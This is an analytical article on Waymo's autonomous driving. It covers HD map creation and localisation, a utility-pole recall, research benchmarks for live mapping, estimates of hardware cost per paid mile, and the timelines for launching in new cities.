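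Measurements of how far away the system can detect things would be more useful than any of this. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the system's maximum detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Tesla requested more time on eight of the agency's questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers to 23 September. The question about detection distances was not among them, so its answer was due on 12 August.

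## How are Waymo's detailed maps made, and how does the car use them?

An accurate HD map still shows a car where the road runs when a dust storm blocks its cameras' view. The argument that maps slow Waymo's spread depends on how much work it takes to make such a map and keep it correct.

### Making the map

Waymo's blog series *The Waymo Driver Handbook* (2020) describes how the maps are made. People drive cars with the full set of sensors down each street, and the lidar builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Waymo processes the recordings into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals, then tests the map before releasing it to the fleet. The maps are unusually detailed. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) mentions the height of a kerb and the exact location of a stop sign. In 2019 three minivans with human drivers began mapping downtown Los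 Angeles and the Miracle Mile district. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is mapping L.A. in hopes of someday introducing driverless taxis* lists potholes, fences and fire hydrants among the things they recorded.

Motional, another robotaxi company that relies on HD maps, has explained how it processes its recordings. According to Sharma (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, its engineers first throw out the faulty ones. Machine-learning models then label the image pixels and lidar points, so that software can delete everything that moves and keep the kerbs, buildings and trees.

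The software next joins many separate drives into one consistent picture, using a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). A car's estimate of its position drifts as it drives. If the estimate is a metre out when the car returns to a landmark after a one-kilometre loop, the software spreads the one-metre correction around the loop. Another model checks for remaining misalignments. The resulting geometric map contains shapes and distances but doesn't identify what the shapes represent.

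A second layer, the semantic map, contains lanes, road boundaries and traffic lights. Software can place a traffic light on this map by finding it in a camera image and checking which lidar points fall on that part of the image. In 2023, though, human annotators at Motional still did most of the work on this layer.

Waymo also maps features that matter for local traffic law, such as San Francisco's Safety Zones, where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. When a bus has stopped near one, a car may not pass it at more than 10 miles an hour unless a sign gives another limit. The mapping team has to distinguish driveways, where a car could emerge, from shopfronts whose roller shutters and dropped kerbs make them look like driveways. Mapping drives also supply training data. In the Los Angeles Fashion District, they recorded hundreds of mannequins on the pavement that software might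 mistake for people about to cross.

### Finding the car's position

Each lidar point has a position relative to the car. Given a guess at where the car is and which way it faces, the software can calculate where each point would fall on the map. With a good guess, the points land on the mapped walls, kerbs and poles. With a poor one, they land beside them. Localisation is the search for the position (x, y) and heading θ that make this mismatch smallest, and the textbook way to write the mismatch is

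E(x, y, θ) = Σᵢ ‖ R(θ) pᵢ + (x, y) − mᵢ ‖²

Here pᵢ is the i-th lidar point as measured from the car, R(θ) rotates it by the car's heading, and mᵢ is the map point nearest to where it lands. The double bars stand for distance, so E is the sum of the squared distances between the live scan and the map.

Suppose satellite positioning and the wheel sensors estimate that the car is at (0, 0), facing north, and the heading is correct. The lidar detects three fixed objects. Positions are given in metres to the right of the car, then metres ahead of it.

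| Object | Position if the guess is right | Position the lidar measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | (4.00, 10.00) | (3.58, 9.81) | (0.42, 0.19) |
| Lamp post | (−3.00, 20.00) | (−3.38, 19.78) | (0.38, 0.22) |
| Fire hydrant | (5.00, 30.00) | (4.60, 29.81) | (0.40, 0.19) |

All three objects appear about 40 centimetres too far left and 20 centimetres too close. The simplest explanation is that the car is 40 centimetres further right and 20 centimetres further forward than the guess. Moving the guess to (0.40, 0.20) cuts E from 0.60 square metres to 0.0014, and the small remainder is measurement noise.

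An error in heading leaves a different pattern. If the car were turned by one degree, the signpost 10 metres ahead would appear to shift sideways by 17 centimetres and the hydrant 30 metres ahead by 52. Because the shift grows with distance, the software can distinguish an error in heading from an error in position.

A real scan has many thousands of points, and the software has to work out which map point each one matches. One common method pairs every point with its nearest neighbour on the map, adjusts the car's estimated position to reduce E, then pairs the points again and repeats until the estimate settles. This needs a fairly good first guess and surroundings with some variety. In a long smooth tunnel, sliding the scan forwards hardly changes E, so the lidar gives the distance to the walls but not to the exit, which the car has to estimate from its wheel and motion sensors.

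Waymo said in the 2016 post that its cars could locate themselves to within 10 centimetres. Satellite positioning in an ordinary phone is often several metres out, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

### The map as a prior

Once the software has the car's position, it can look up what should be nearby. Waymo's handbook gives the example of another car approaching a junction from the side. The sensors measure its speed and the map shows that it has a stop sign, so the Waymo can react early if the other car is coming too fast to stop. The map also shows which streets are one-way, which helps the software respond quickly to a car driving the wrong way. Maps also help when road markings and signs are hidden. Snow covered lane lines and stop signs in Las Vegas in February 2023, but Sharma wrote that this did not ground Motional's robotaxis, because their computers already had both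 stored.

Waymo addressed the debate over "to map or not to map" in the second of ten lessons it published in August 2026. It treats the map as another input alongside the sensors, a "mental memory" that is especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The map is a prior, a term from statistics for what one expects before seeing new evidence.

Strong sensor evidence can overrule the map, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one stretch of lane in a thousand has changed since the last map update. The cameras and lidar detect a row of cones across the lane, a reading 10,000 times more likely if the lane is closed than if it is open. The probability of a closure then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and the car should act on its sensors. If the only evidence is a faint line slightly out of place, which is 20 times more likely on a changed road, the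 probability of a change rises to just 2 per cent and the map is probably still right. A neural network that takes the map as an input can learn a similar weighting from examples.

*Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) measured how much a stored map helps a camera-based system. With a map that software had built from other drives along the same streets, the system's score for drawing the lanes and road edges around the car rose from 0.669 to 0.750 out of 1. The map was made from camera data and was geometrically less accurate than a lidar map would have been, so the benefit does not depend on centimetre precision.

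Waymo's cars find road changes by comparing their live sensor data with the stored map. In 2016 the cars only reported changes to Waymo's mapping team, which then updated the map. In 2020 Waymo wrote that it had automated most of the work of sharing changes with the fleet, with the team checking some of them first. The work is evidently unfinished, because a Waymo job advert, *Staff Software Engineer / Technical Lead Manager*, describes change detection as "a key component to scaling our mapping capabilities".

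### The utility-pole recall

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix turned into an alley and hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over. It was moving at 8 miles an hour, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt. The poles along the alley stood at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow lines on both sides marked the path for vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which it filed with NHTSA that June, sets out four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

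- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface for driving.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole lay in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided anyway.

The second condition suggests that the sensors did detect the pole. The software misjudged how much it mattered, and the map, which should have kept the car away anyway, was missing information at that spot. This partly supports Musk's complaint that maps make a system brittle, since a car with a correct map would probably have stayed clear. But a car with no map would have had only the faulty damage score to go on.

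Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected cars between 29 May and 3 June. It also added hard edges to the map near poles and similar permanent objects, and every car was using the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. Waymo could make the repair quickly because it owns the whole fleet. The recall also shows that maps can need correcting even where the street hasn't changed. The missing edge was not caused by a change in the alley, and Waymo had to look for the same omission near poles everywhere else its cars drove.

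### How much work is it to map a city?

Chicago makes a reasonable example, because there is a reported number of cars. Drive Tesla Canada's *Waymo Begins Chicago Mapping, Announces Charlotte Driverless Expansion* put Waymo's initial effort at roughly 10 vehicles in parts of the city. The other inputs are assumptions. Chicago has about 4,000 miles of streets. Each street needs at least one pass in each direction, and probably more, to fill in whatever parked lorries hid the first time. The driving time is

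days = (miles of street × passes) / (cars × average speed × hours a day)

| | Quick case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes along each street | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Average speed (mph) | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Hours of driving a day | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Total miles | 8,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Days with 10 cars | 7 | 17 | 83 |

In the middle case, ten cars would record the whole city in under three weeks. Together they would spend about 1,300 hours on the road, and at $50 an hour the drivers would cost some $67,000. More cars would shorten the time in proportion. Chicago covers about 230 square miles. Lambert reported that Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week in October 2026, but the mapping behind those announcements may have taken much longer.

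Processing probably takes more labour than driving. Sharma wrote in 2023 that an HD map of a mid-sized American city could take months to make, and called this a "significant headwind" for companies trying to expand quickly. If annotators needed two hours for each mile of street, which is another assumption, Chicago would take 8,000 hours, or four weeks for a team of 50. A machine-learning tool at Motional cut the time annotators spent adding semantic information by 21 per cent, which would save about 1,700 of those hours. Motional's goal was to cut the time needed to map a city from weeks to days. A company can also speed up annotation by hiring more people, so the work may cost money without adding many weeks.

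Checking the finished map comes next. Validating the whole driving system in the new city is a separate and larger job, but the two are easy to confuse because the same cars do both. 9to5Google's *Waymo starts testing self-driving cars in Chicago and Charlotte* reports that Waymo keeps human drivers at the wheel for months in a new city, partly to learn its traffic patterns and unusual situations. *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026) reports that human drivers were due to start mapping and testing in Toronto, a city of similar size to Chicago, in October 2026 for a launch in 2028. Even in the slow case, the mapping drives would take 83 days, less than a fifth of the time before the earliest possible launch date. On these assumptions, mapping drives explain little of the wait, though a long annotation queue could explain more.

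### The case against HD maps

The most common objection to detailed maps is the work of keeping them current, and how serious a problem this is depends on fleet size. If a Chicago fleet drove 200,000 miles a week, its cars would pass an average stretch of street 50 times and notice most changes quickly, at almost no extra cost. Quiet streets would get far fewer visits. A town with a dozen robotaxis would have out-of-date maps more often, or would need special trips to refresh them. Upkeep is therefore the biggest problem in the thinly populated places that a company reaches last.

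Brittleness is harder to assess from outside. Any map will sometimes be wrong, so a robotaxi must be able to drive safely when it is, and critics can fairly ask why a car with that ability needs a map at all. The answer depends on how often the map is wrong. Suppose a car makes errors 100 times as often where its map is wrong, and one stretch of road in a thousand is mapped wrongly. Its overall error rate would be only about 10 per cent higher than with a perfect map, while a car with no map would make errors 100 times as often everywhere.

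This arithmetic holds only if the software copes with a bad map as well as it would with none, which may not be true. Networks that always train with lidar do badly when they lose it, and a network that always trains with a correct map could come to depend on the map in the same way. Engineers can reduce this dependence by removing or corrupting the map during some of the training. The utility-pole crash was a minor case of software failing to make up for a gap in the map, and Waymo has published no count of how often such gaps matter.

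Coverage is the objection most relevant to the scaling argument, because a robotaxi that needs a map cannot take a passenger beyond its edge. Alex Kendall, co-founder of the British company Wayve, told Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, that Wayve's pitch to investors in 2017 was to do without "infrastructure like high-definition maps" and put the intelligence in the car. The United States has roughly 4 million miles of public road. Driving all of it four times would take 16 million miles, about what Waymo's fleet drives in a month. But at two hours of annotation per mile of road, people would need 8 million hours, or 4,000 working years, to process the recordings. That much driving is manageable but that much hand annotation is not, so whether maps can cover a country depends on how much of the processing can be automated.

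### Drawing the map while driving

In the main research alternative, the car draws its own map as it drives. A network takes pictures from cameras around the car and outputs lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges as lines, usually within an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide centred on the car. A line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is within a set tolerance. Researchers test tolerances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and average the results into a score from 0 to 100. The strictest tolerance is five times the 10 centimetres Waymo gives for localisation.

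For some years, mapping scores on the nuScenes collection of drives looked better than they should have because many of the test streets also appear in the training data. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the overlap at 79.4 per cent. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines the car's sensors with aerial pictures, scored 84.4 on the original test set but 54.0 on the parts of it outside the training area. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) retrained the driving model SparseDrive with no overlap between training and test streets, and its mapping accuracy fell by 59 per cent.

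On fair tests, scores have improved but remain modest. Zheng and colleagues' system, using cameras alone, reached 35.3 on nuScenes in October 2026, compared with 27.5 for the best earlier methods they retrained. It reached 63.3 on Argoverse 2, another collection of drives. A month later Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, reported 54.9 on nuScenes using cameras and satellite pictures, compared with 40.3 for MapTracker, a camera-only method. The 54.9 and the 35.3 are not comparable because they come from different test sets. MapTracker scored 40.3 on the set Kim and colleagues used but 27.5 on the stricter one Zheng and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues' system scored lowest, 36.6, on lane dividers, which a car needs to stay in its lane.

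Kim and colleagues also blacked out the cameras. With all six dark, one version of their system still scored 40.1 from the satellite picture alone, about what MapTracker scored with every camera working. MapTracker fell to 0.1 without its cameras. This is strong evidence that stored information is valuable, and it comes from the field that is trying to do without HD maps. Satellite pictures cost much less than sending cars down every street, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they go out of date when crews repaint or rebuild a road. They also don't help in tunnels or under dense trees.

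An end-to-end model can drive without drawing a map, and camera-only planners have done well on the NAVSIM benchmark. But Poh and colleagues found that these scores are inflated too, because 89.6 per cent of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. On scenes that neither version of a planner had trained on, the version that had never trained on the same streets scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, than the version that had. Most of the difference came from leaving the road or passing too close to other objects. Some models predicted stretches of road that no camera could see from where the car stood. DrivoR, which never had to draw a map during training, lost 3.4 points.

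These models in effect store a map of familiar streets in their weights, which nobody can inspect or correct. If the same holds for commercial camera-only systems, opening a new city without an HD map would still require a good deal of local driving data. However, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh drives from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a test that partly uses artificially rendered scenes, while Poh and colleagues found drops of about 11 points for two other planners on real Pittsburgh recordings. The models in both studies also trained on fewer than about 100,000 short scenes, and a company with video from millions of cars may get software that depends much less on having seen a particular street.

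### Maps that Waymo's own model draws

Besides hand-made maps and live ones, a third option is a stored map made by software. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) presents a method that works out the centre lines of lanes from the paths vehicles have driven. In unfamiliar places the method scored 44.6, 46 per cent better than a well-known live-mapping method, and it reached 70.3 on a dataset with many more recorded paths. Such a map improves as more vehicles pass, which suits a company with a busy fleet.

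Waymo is moving in this direction. It says its world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, also produces HD maps. The post gives no accuracy figures and does not specify whether the maps are for the car on the road, the mapping team or both. Waymo still defends stored maps in the ten lessons, published later, and credits an "AI-driven mapping system" with keeping them current. It has advertised for engineers to "automate the creation of Waymo's HD maps", but another of its job adverts says the team uses "a combination of automatic and manual techniques", so people still do some of the work.

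This weakens the mapping premise, because it reduces the annotation hours that made national coverage look impossible. Improvements in live mapping would also make Waymo's stored maps cheaper, because software that can draw a street correctly from one pass, in a fraction of a second, on a car's computer should do even better in a data centre with ten passes, lidar data and all night to run. A camera-only car would still be able to turn down a road that no company vehicle had ever visited. That advantage matters little for a taxi service in a city the fleet drives every day, but much more for rural trips and cars that people own.

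## How much does the extra hardware add to the cost of a ride?

A company can use its map of a city in every car there, so the map costs less per ride as the fleet grows, but Waymo has to buy sensors and computers for each car it adds. The claim that the extra hardware makes rides more expensive rests on this expense, which is hard to estimate because Waymo describes its newest equipment as cheaper without giving a price. Almost all the available dollar figures are outside estimates, and those for the newest equipment differ by a factor of four.

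### What the cars cost

Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla* (January 2026) reports the most complete set of estimates, which come from the bank Morgan Stanley. The fifth-generation Waymo is a Jaguar I-PACE, which sells for around $75,000, with self-driving equipment that adds $120,000 to $130,000. Its successor, the Ojai, is an electric van that the Chinese brand Zeekr makes only for Waymo. A similar van retails for about $38,000, and the bank thinks the sixth-generation equipment adds $85,000, for a total of roughly $125,000. The bank estimates that a Tesla robotaxi, currently a Model Y, costs about $36,000 and expects the Cybercab to cost $25,000. Tesla's own target for the Cybercab was $30,000, according to Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025).

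Both Waymo totals start from retail prices, but large buyers pay less. longform.social reports that Waymo got its Jaguars for about $50,000 each because it bought thousands of them. That would bring the total to about $175,000.

A much lower estimate for the Ojai, $75,000, probably comes from It Can Think's *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, written soon after Tesla began testing robotaxis in Austin. The post adds up $40,000 for the van, $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for the computer and $10,000 for assembly. It calls the sensor figure "basically made up", though the figure is close to a Bloomberg estimate of $9,300 seen second-hand on Reddit. The computer figure is the price of a workstation with two Nvidia graphics cards, and the writer doubted that Waymo was paying that much. In March 2026, Gary Black Tracker (2026), a feed that follows an investor, gave the same four amounts without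 these caveats.

### Where "under $20,000" comes from

Many articles put the sixth-generation equipment at under $20,000 per car, and some credit that figure to Waymo, but the company's February 2026 announcement doesn't include it. Waymo attributes the lower cost to falling lidar and radar prices across the industry, its own chips and fewer cameras.

The $20,000 figure for hardware cost seems to have first appeared in December 2025, in Electrek's *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument with quick test to fully autonomous* (2025), which named no source for it. The sentence that gave the figure also credited a cost cut of more than 50 per cent to the fifth generation. Two months later, Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* repeated the figure, citing the December article, but credited the 50 per cent cut to the sixth generation. That same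 month, newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) attributed both numbers to Waymo. In May, Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* called the $20,000 a "hardware cost target". Live in the Future, a website that analyses the industry, credited the figure to Engadget, which had cited Electrek.

The number may still be right, and Dolgov's remark that the new hardware costs about as much as a fancy driver-assistance system is consistent with it. But the number is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's $85,000. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gave a total of $125,000 in the same paragraph as a $38,000 van and equipment under $20,000, which leaves at least $67,000 unexplained.

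Tariffs account for only part of the difference between the Electrek and Morgan Stanley figures. Waymo imports the van from China without self-driving or connectivity technology (TTNews, 2026) and installs its system in Arizona. The United States charges a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric vehicles, but The Next Web values the stripped-down body at $10,000 to $20,000, so the tariff would be no more than $20,000. Assembly labour must account for some of the rest. The two figures may also measure different things. Electrek's could be the price of parts at high volume, and Morgan Stanley's could be the cost of building and equipping a small number of vans.

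| Car | Base vehicle | Self-driving equipment | Total | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE | $75,000 | $120,000–130,000 | about $200,000 | Morgan Stanley, in Molla |
| Ojai, high estimate | $38,000 | $85,000 | about $125,000 | Morgan Stanley, in Molla |
| Ojai, middle estimate | $40,000 | $34,000 | about $75,000 | It Can Think |
| Ojai, low estimate | $38,000 | under $20,000 | under $58,000 | Electrek for the equipment |
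| Tesla Model Y | – | – | about $36,000 | Morgan Stanley, in Molla |
| Tesla Cybercab | – | – | $25,000 | Morgan Stanley forecast, in Molla |

### Falling lidar prices

Lidar cost about $75,000 a unit when Musk first called it too expensive in the early 2010s, according to Contrary Research. By June 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was charging around $200 and the American company Luminar around $500. Carmakers had begun putting lidar in ordinary cars, which let suppliers spread the cost of design and factories over far more units.

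Higher volume probably explains only part of the fall. A common rule of thumb is that a manufactured product gets about 20 per cent cheaper each time cumulative output doubles. At that rate, a fall from $75,000 to $500 would take about 22 doublings, a several-million-fold increase in cumulative output. Manufacturers also replaced spinning assemblies of separately mounted lasers with designs that do much more of the work on chips. A lidar for a private car usually covers only the road ahead, while a robotaxi needs to detect things all around it. Waymo designs its own units to do this, and they probably cost more than $500.

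The clearest evidence that lidar prices have fallen comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It stopped developing its own lidar in late 2024, partly because outside suppliers' prices had fallen faster than it expected.

Sensors were never most of the equipment's cost, though. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate that the sensors cost $12,700 on a Jaguar Waymo and $400 on a Tesla. If that estimate and Morgan Stanley's figure for the equipment are about right, sensors made up only a tenth of the Waymo's equipment cost. The rest paid for the computer, wiring, power supply and the labour of modifying a finished car. The sixth generation should need less of that labour, since Waymo now works with carmakers to have the base vehicles ready for its equipment.

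Camera-only robotaxis would need some of this hardware too. Waymo built a backup into its computer because there is no human to take over, and the same is true of a driverless Tesla. So the price difference between a Waymo and a Tesla is an upper limit on what lidar and radar add to the cost, and is probably well above the true figure.

### Cost per paid mile

A robotaxi earns money only while it carries a passenger, so the hardware's cost has to come out of those miles:

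extra cost per paid mile = extra hardware cost / (lifetime miles × share of miles with a passenger)

If a car lasts 300,000 miles and carries paying riders for half of them, it has 150,000 paid miles. An extra $20,000 of hardware then adds about 13 cents to the cost of each paid mile, and an extra $100,000 adds about 67 cents. For a four-mile ride, the added cost is about 53 cents or $2.67.

The assumption of 300,000 miles is reasonable. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that about 3,000 cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. At that rate, a car would reach 300,000 miles in a little over four years. It is less certain that the car and its battery would last that long. According to longform.social, the I-PACE is notorious for poor reliability, particularly of its batteries.

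| Lifetime miles | Share of miles paid | $20,000 extra | $100,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 50% | $0.27 | $1.33 |
| 300,000 | 40% | $0.17 | $0.83 |
| 300,000 | 50% | $0.13 | $0.67 |
| 300,000 | 60% | $0.11 | $0.56 |
| 500,000 | 50% | $0.08 | $0.40 |

The formula leaves out interest. If the company borrows at 9 per cent and pays off the hardware steadily over those four years, the 13 cents rises to about 16 and the 67 cents to about 80.

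The $100,000 column can apply to new hardware as well as old, because Morgan Stanley's estimates for the Ojai and the Cybercab are also $100,000 apart. On the bank's figures, a Jaguar costs about $164,000 more than a Model Y, or $1.09 per paid mile, and an Ojai about $89,000 more, or 59 cents. The Ojai's disadvantage is 26 cents if the total from It Can Think is closer, and at most 15 cents with Electrek's equipment figure. The difference in sensors alone is 8 cents, using the 2024 estimate for the Jaguar.

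### Empty miles in California

The share of paid miles is the only part of the formula that outsiders can check, because California's regulator publishes it. Hubbard reported that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of them without a rider. The empty share had been 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Total miles rose 18 per cent while rides fell 3 per cent to 4.08 million, and miles with no ride assigned rose by half. Rides averaged 4.25 miles.

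Hubbard suggests three possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than demand grew over a slow July and August, or sent cars to prepare new territory. It had also only just resumed freeway driving after a pause of more than two months, so cars may have been badly placed for the next ride. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but the first two would be effects of growth, since a company that adds cars before riders will look inefficient for a while.

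The drop in the share of miles that are paid is still expensive. With $100,000 of extra hardware, a fall from 58.9 to 52.1 per cent raises the hardware cost per paid mile from 57 to 64 cents. Empty miles also wear out the rest of the car and use electricity. For a $125,000 Ojai that lasts 300,000 miles and uses 9 cents of electricity a mile, returning to the spring's share would save about 11 cents per paid mile. That is almost as much as $20,000 of equipment adds, so if Electrek's figure is right, better dispatching could lower the price of a ride nearly as much as removing the lidar, the radar and the computer together.

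### The other costs and the fare

Waymo doesn't publish the running costs that camera-only fleets also have. The table below gives rough estimates for a car that drives 190 miles a day, half of them paid. The insurance figure is an estimate from Live in the Future, and the remote assistance rate comes from Hubbard's California data. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Cost | Basis | Per paid mile |
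|---|---|---|
| Charging | 0.45 kilowatt-hours a mile at $0.20 each | $0.18 |
| Cleaning | $20 a day | $0.21 |
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | $0.23 |
| Depot space and staff | $15 a day | $0.16 |
| Remote assistance | 4.9 requests per 1,000 miles at $2 each | $0.02 |
| Total | | $0.80 |

Remote assistance would cost more if staff spent much of their time waiting for requests, but tripling that cost adds only 4 cents. The total leaves out repairs, mapping, engineering and the base vehicle, though it is still useful for comparison. An extra $100,000 of hardware nearly doubles these running costs, while $20,000 adds about a sixth.

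Fares are also uncertain. In February 2026 Electrek put Waymo's price at $5.72 a kilometre and Tesla's at $1.99, or about $9.20 and $3.20 a mile. At that rate, the average California ride on Waymo would cost $39, which seems too high, so the sample probably consisted of short trips. Fares can also be estimated from revenue. The Next Web reported in May that Waymo was earning an estimated $350 million a year and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. That works out at about $13 a ride, or $3.20 to $3.40 a mile at the ride lengths recorded in California this year. The true average is higher if the revenue estimate dates from a time when Waymo gave fewer rides.

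Assuming a cautious fare of $3.20, equipment costing $20,000 takes up about 4 per cent of the fare, and equipment costing $100,000 takes up about 21 per cent. A company could easily absorb 4 per cent, while 21 per cent matters a lot to its profit but still leaves room for one.

Hardware also accounts for little of the difference between the two companies' fares. By Electrek's numbers, Waymo charged about $6 a mile more than Tesla, while the largest hardware gap in the estimates above is $1.09. Waymo can charge that much because enough riders will pay it, and Tesla's low fare may be introductory. If Tesla expands and keeps its price near $3.20 a mile, Waymo will have to accept a much smaller margin, and hardware costs will take up a larger share of that margin.

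### Lower profit or slower growth

In June 2025 Steve Man of Bloomberg Intelligence said in Benzinga's *Tesla Vehicle Production Cost '1/7' That Of Waymo* that a company building cars for a fraction of the price can "get more of these vehicles out on the road". This is true only if money is short. Otherwise, expensive hardware lowers a company's profit without reducing the number of cars it buys.

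Waymo has had little trouble raising money so far. In February it announced that it had raised $16 billion of equity at a valuation of $126 billion, with Alphabet remaining the majority investor (Waymo 2026, *Accelerating our global growth*). In October it borrowed for the first time, seeking a little over $3 billion and getting $5 billion (Dina 2026, *Complement our equity financing with debt*). It plans to use some of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

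Buying 16,000 Ojais at Morgan Stanley's price would cost $2 billion, compared with about $580 million for the same number of Model Ys. The $1.4 billion difference is about 7 per cent of the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026, so the cost of sensors and computers is unlikely to stop Waymo from reaching 20,000 cars.

Waymo's fleet also grew with the old hardware, from just over 2,500 cars in January to 4,000 in October. When Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in three cities, only about 300 of the vans were in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Jaguar I-PACEs costing $175,000 to $200,000 still provided most of the rides. These cars were very expensive, as the argument claims, but Alphabet and the other investors paid for them. Jaguar no longer makes the I-PACE, so its price has little effect on how fast Waymo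 grows from here.

Dina cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate on Waymo's loan is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, three-quarters of The Next Web's estimate of Waymo's annual revenue. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth* cites a source who said, before the deal closed, that it would be among the largest financings on record for a company with negative EBITDA, meaning one that loses money even before interest, tax and depreciation.

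Hardware prices would matter much more if Waymo had to pay for new cars out of its own earnings. If each car earned $1 per paid mile after running costs, it would make about $34,700 a year. An operator that reinvested all of this could expand a fleet of $125,000 Ojais by about 28 per cent a year, ignoring cars that wear out. At $58,000 each, the fleet could grow by 60 per cent a year, and a fleet of $36,000 Model Ys could almost double each year. After five years, the fleets would be about 3, 10 and 29 times their original size. Tesla's advantage in this case would be very large, provided its cars could earn the same $1 per mile without a safety monitor on board.

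At Morgan Stanley's prices, 200,000 Ojais would cost $25 billion and 200,000 Model Ys would cost $7.2 billion. Alphabet could afford the difference, but it would expect a return, and Waymo would need to show that its better service or safety record was worth the extra money.

Smaller towns remain a problem even with unlimited capital. If a car there drives 80 miles a day, 40 per cent of them paid, and the company replaces it after five years, it has only about 58,000 paid miles over which to recover the car's cost, against 150,000 in the earlier example. Daily costs such as cleaning and insurance are also spread over fewer rides. With the same running costs per day and per mile as before, a $38,000 Ojai van would cost about $3.00 per paid mile with $20,000 of equipment and about $4.10 with $85,000 of equipment. A Model Y would cost about $2.65. At a fare of $3.20 a mile, the Ojai with the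 cheaper equipment would narrowly cover its costs, while the more expensive version would lose about $0.90 per paid mile.

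## How long does it take Waymo to open a new city?

Waymo can buy more cars, but it has to spend months preparing for a new city before they can carry passengers there. In November 2025 it announced that it was coming to San Diego and Las Vegas. It carried its first public riders in San Diego ten months later and had some in Las Vegas by late October 2026. If maps slow Waymo's expansion, mapping should account for a large part of that wait.

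### The stages of a launch

Waymo follows much the same steps in each new city. Employees first drive the cars by hand to map the city, learn local driving habits and collect road data, according to ArenaEV's *Waymo robotaxis roll out in 4 new cities*. Next the software drives while a specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo then removes the specialist, and for some weeks the driverless cars carry only employees. It next invites people from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone with the app hail a ride.

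Much of the local software work happens while the specialist is still in the car. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares the software's driving in the new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for local conditions that the software handles poorly. Engineers then refine the software, check the changes in simulation and on the road, and include them in regular releases.

Alongside the driving, Waymo has to set up depots and chargers, teach local police and fire crews how to deal with a driverless car, and, in some states, get permits. A camera-only company would have to do all of this too.

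Waymo's cars use a map to drive, so the company has to finish mapping an area before its first driverless test there. Mapping therefore doesn't explain any delay after that test.

### How the waits have changed

The table gives the dates for eleven cities. "First public riders" means the first people from outside the company, usually by invitation.

| City | First mapping or testing | First driverless tests | First public riders | Open to everyone |
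|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | – | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Los Angeles | 2019 | – | 2024 (paid rides) | 2024 |
| Miami | – | 18 Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | – |
| Dallas | 2025 | after 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 |
| Houston | 2025 | after 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 |
| San Antonio | 2025 | after 18 Nov 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Nashville | – | – | Apr 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
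| Las Vegas | from Nov 2025 | July 2026 | by 21 Oct 2026 | not by 21 Oct 2026 |
| San Diego | 2025 | July–Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Tampa | – | July–Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Denver | – | July–Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | – |

EVMagz (2026) gives the years for Phoenix and the month for Miami, and dates the San Francisco launch to 2024. *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025) reported the start of driverless operation in Miami. Most of the dates for opening to everyone come from Waymo. Business Observer's *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa* (2026) dates the September launch to Tuesday the 1st, while Electrek dates it to the Monday.

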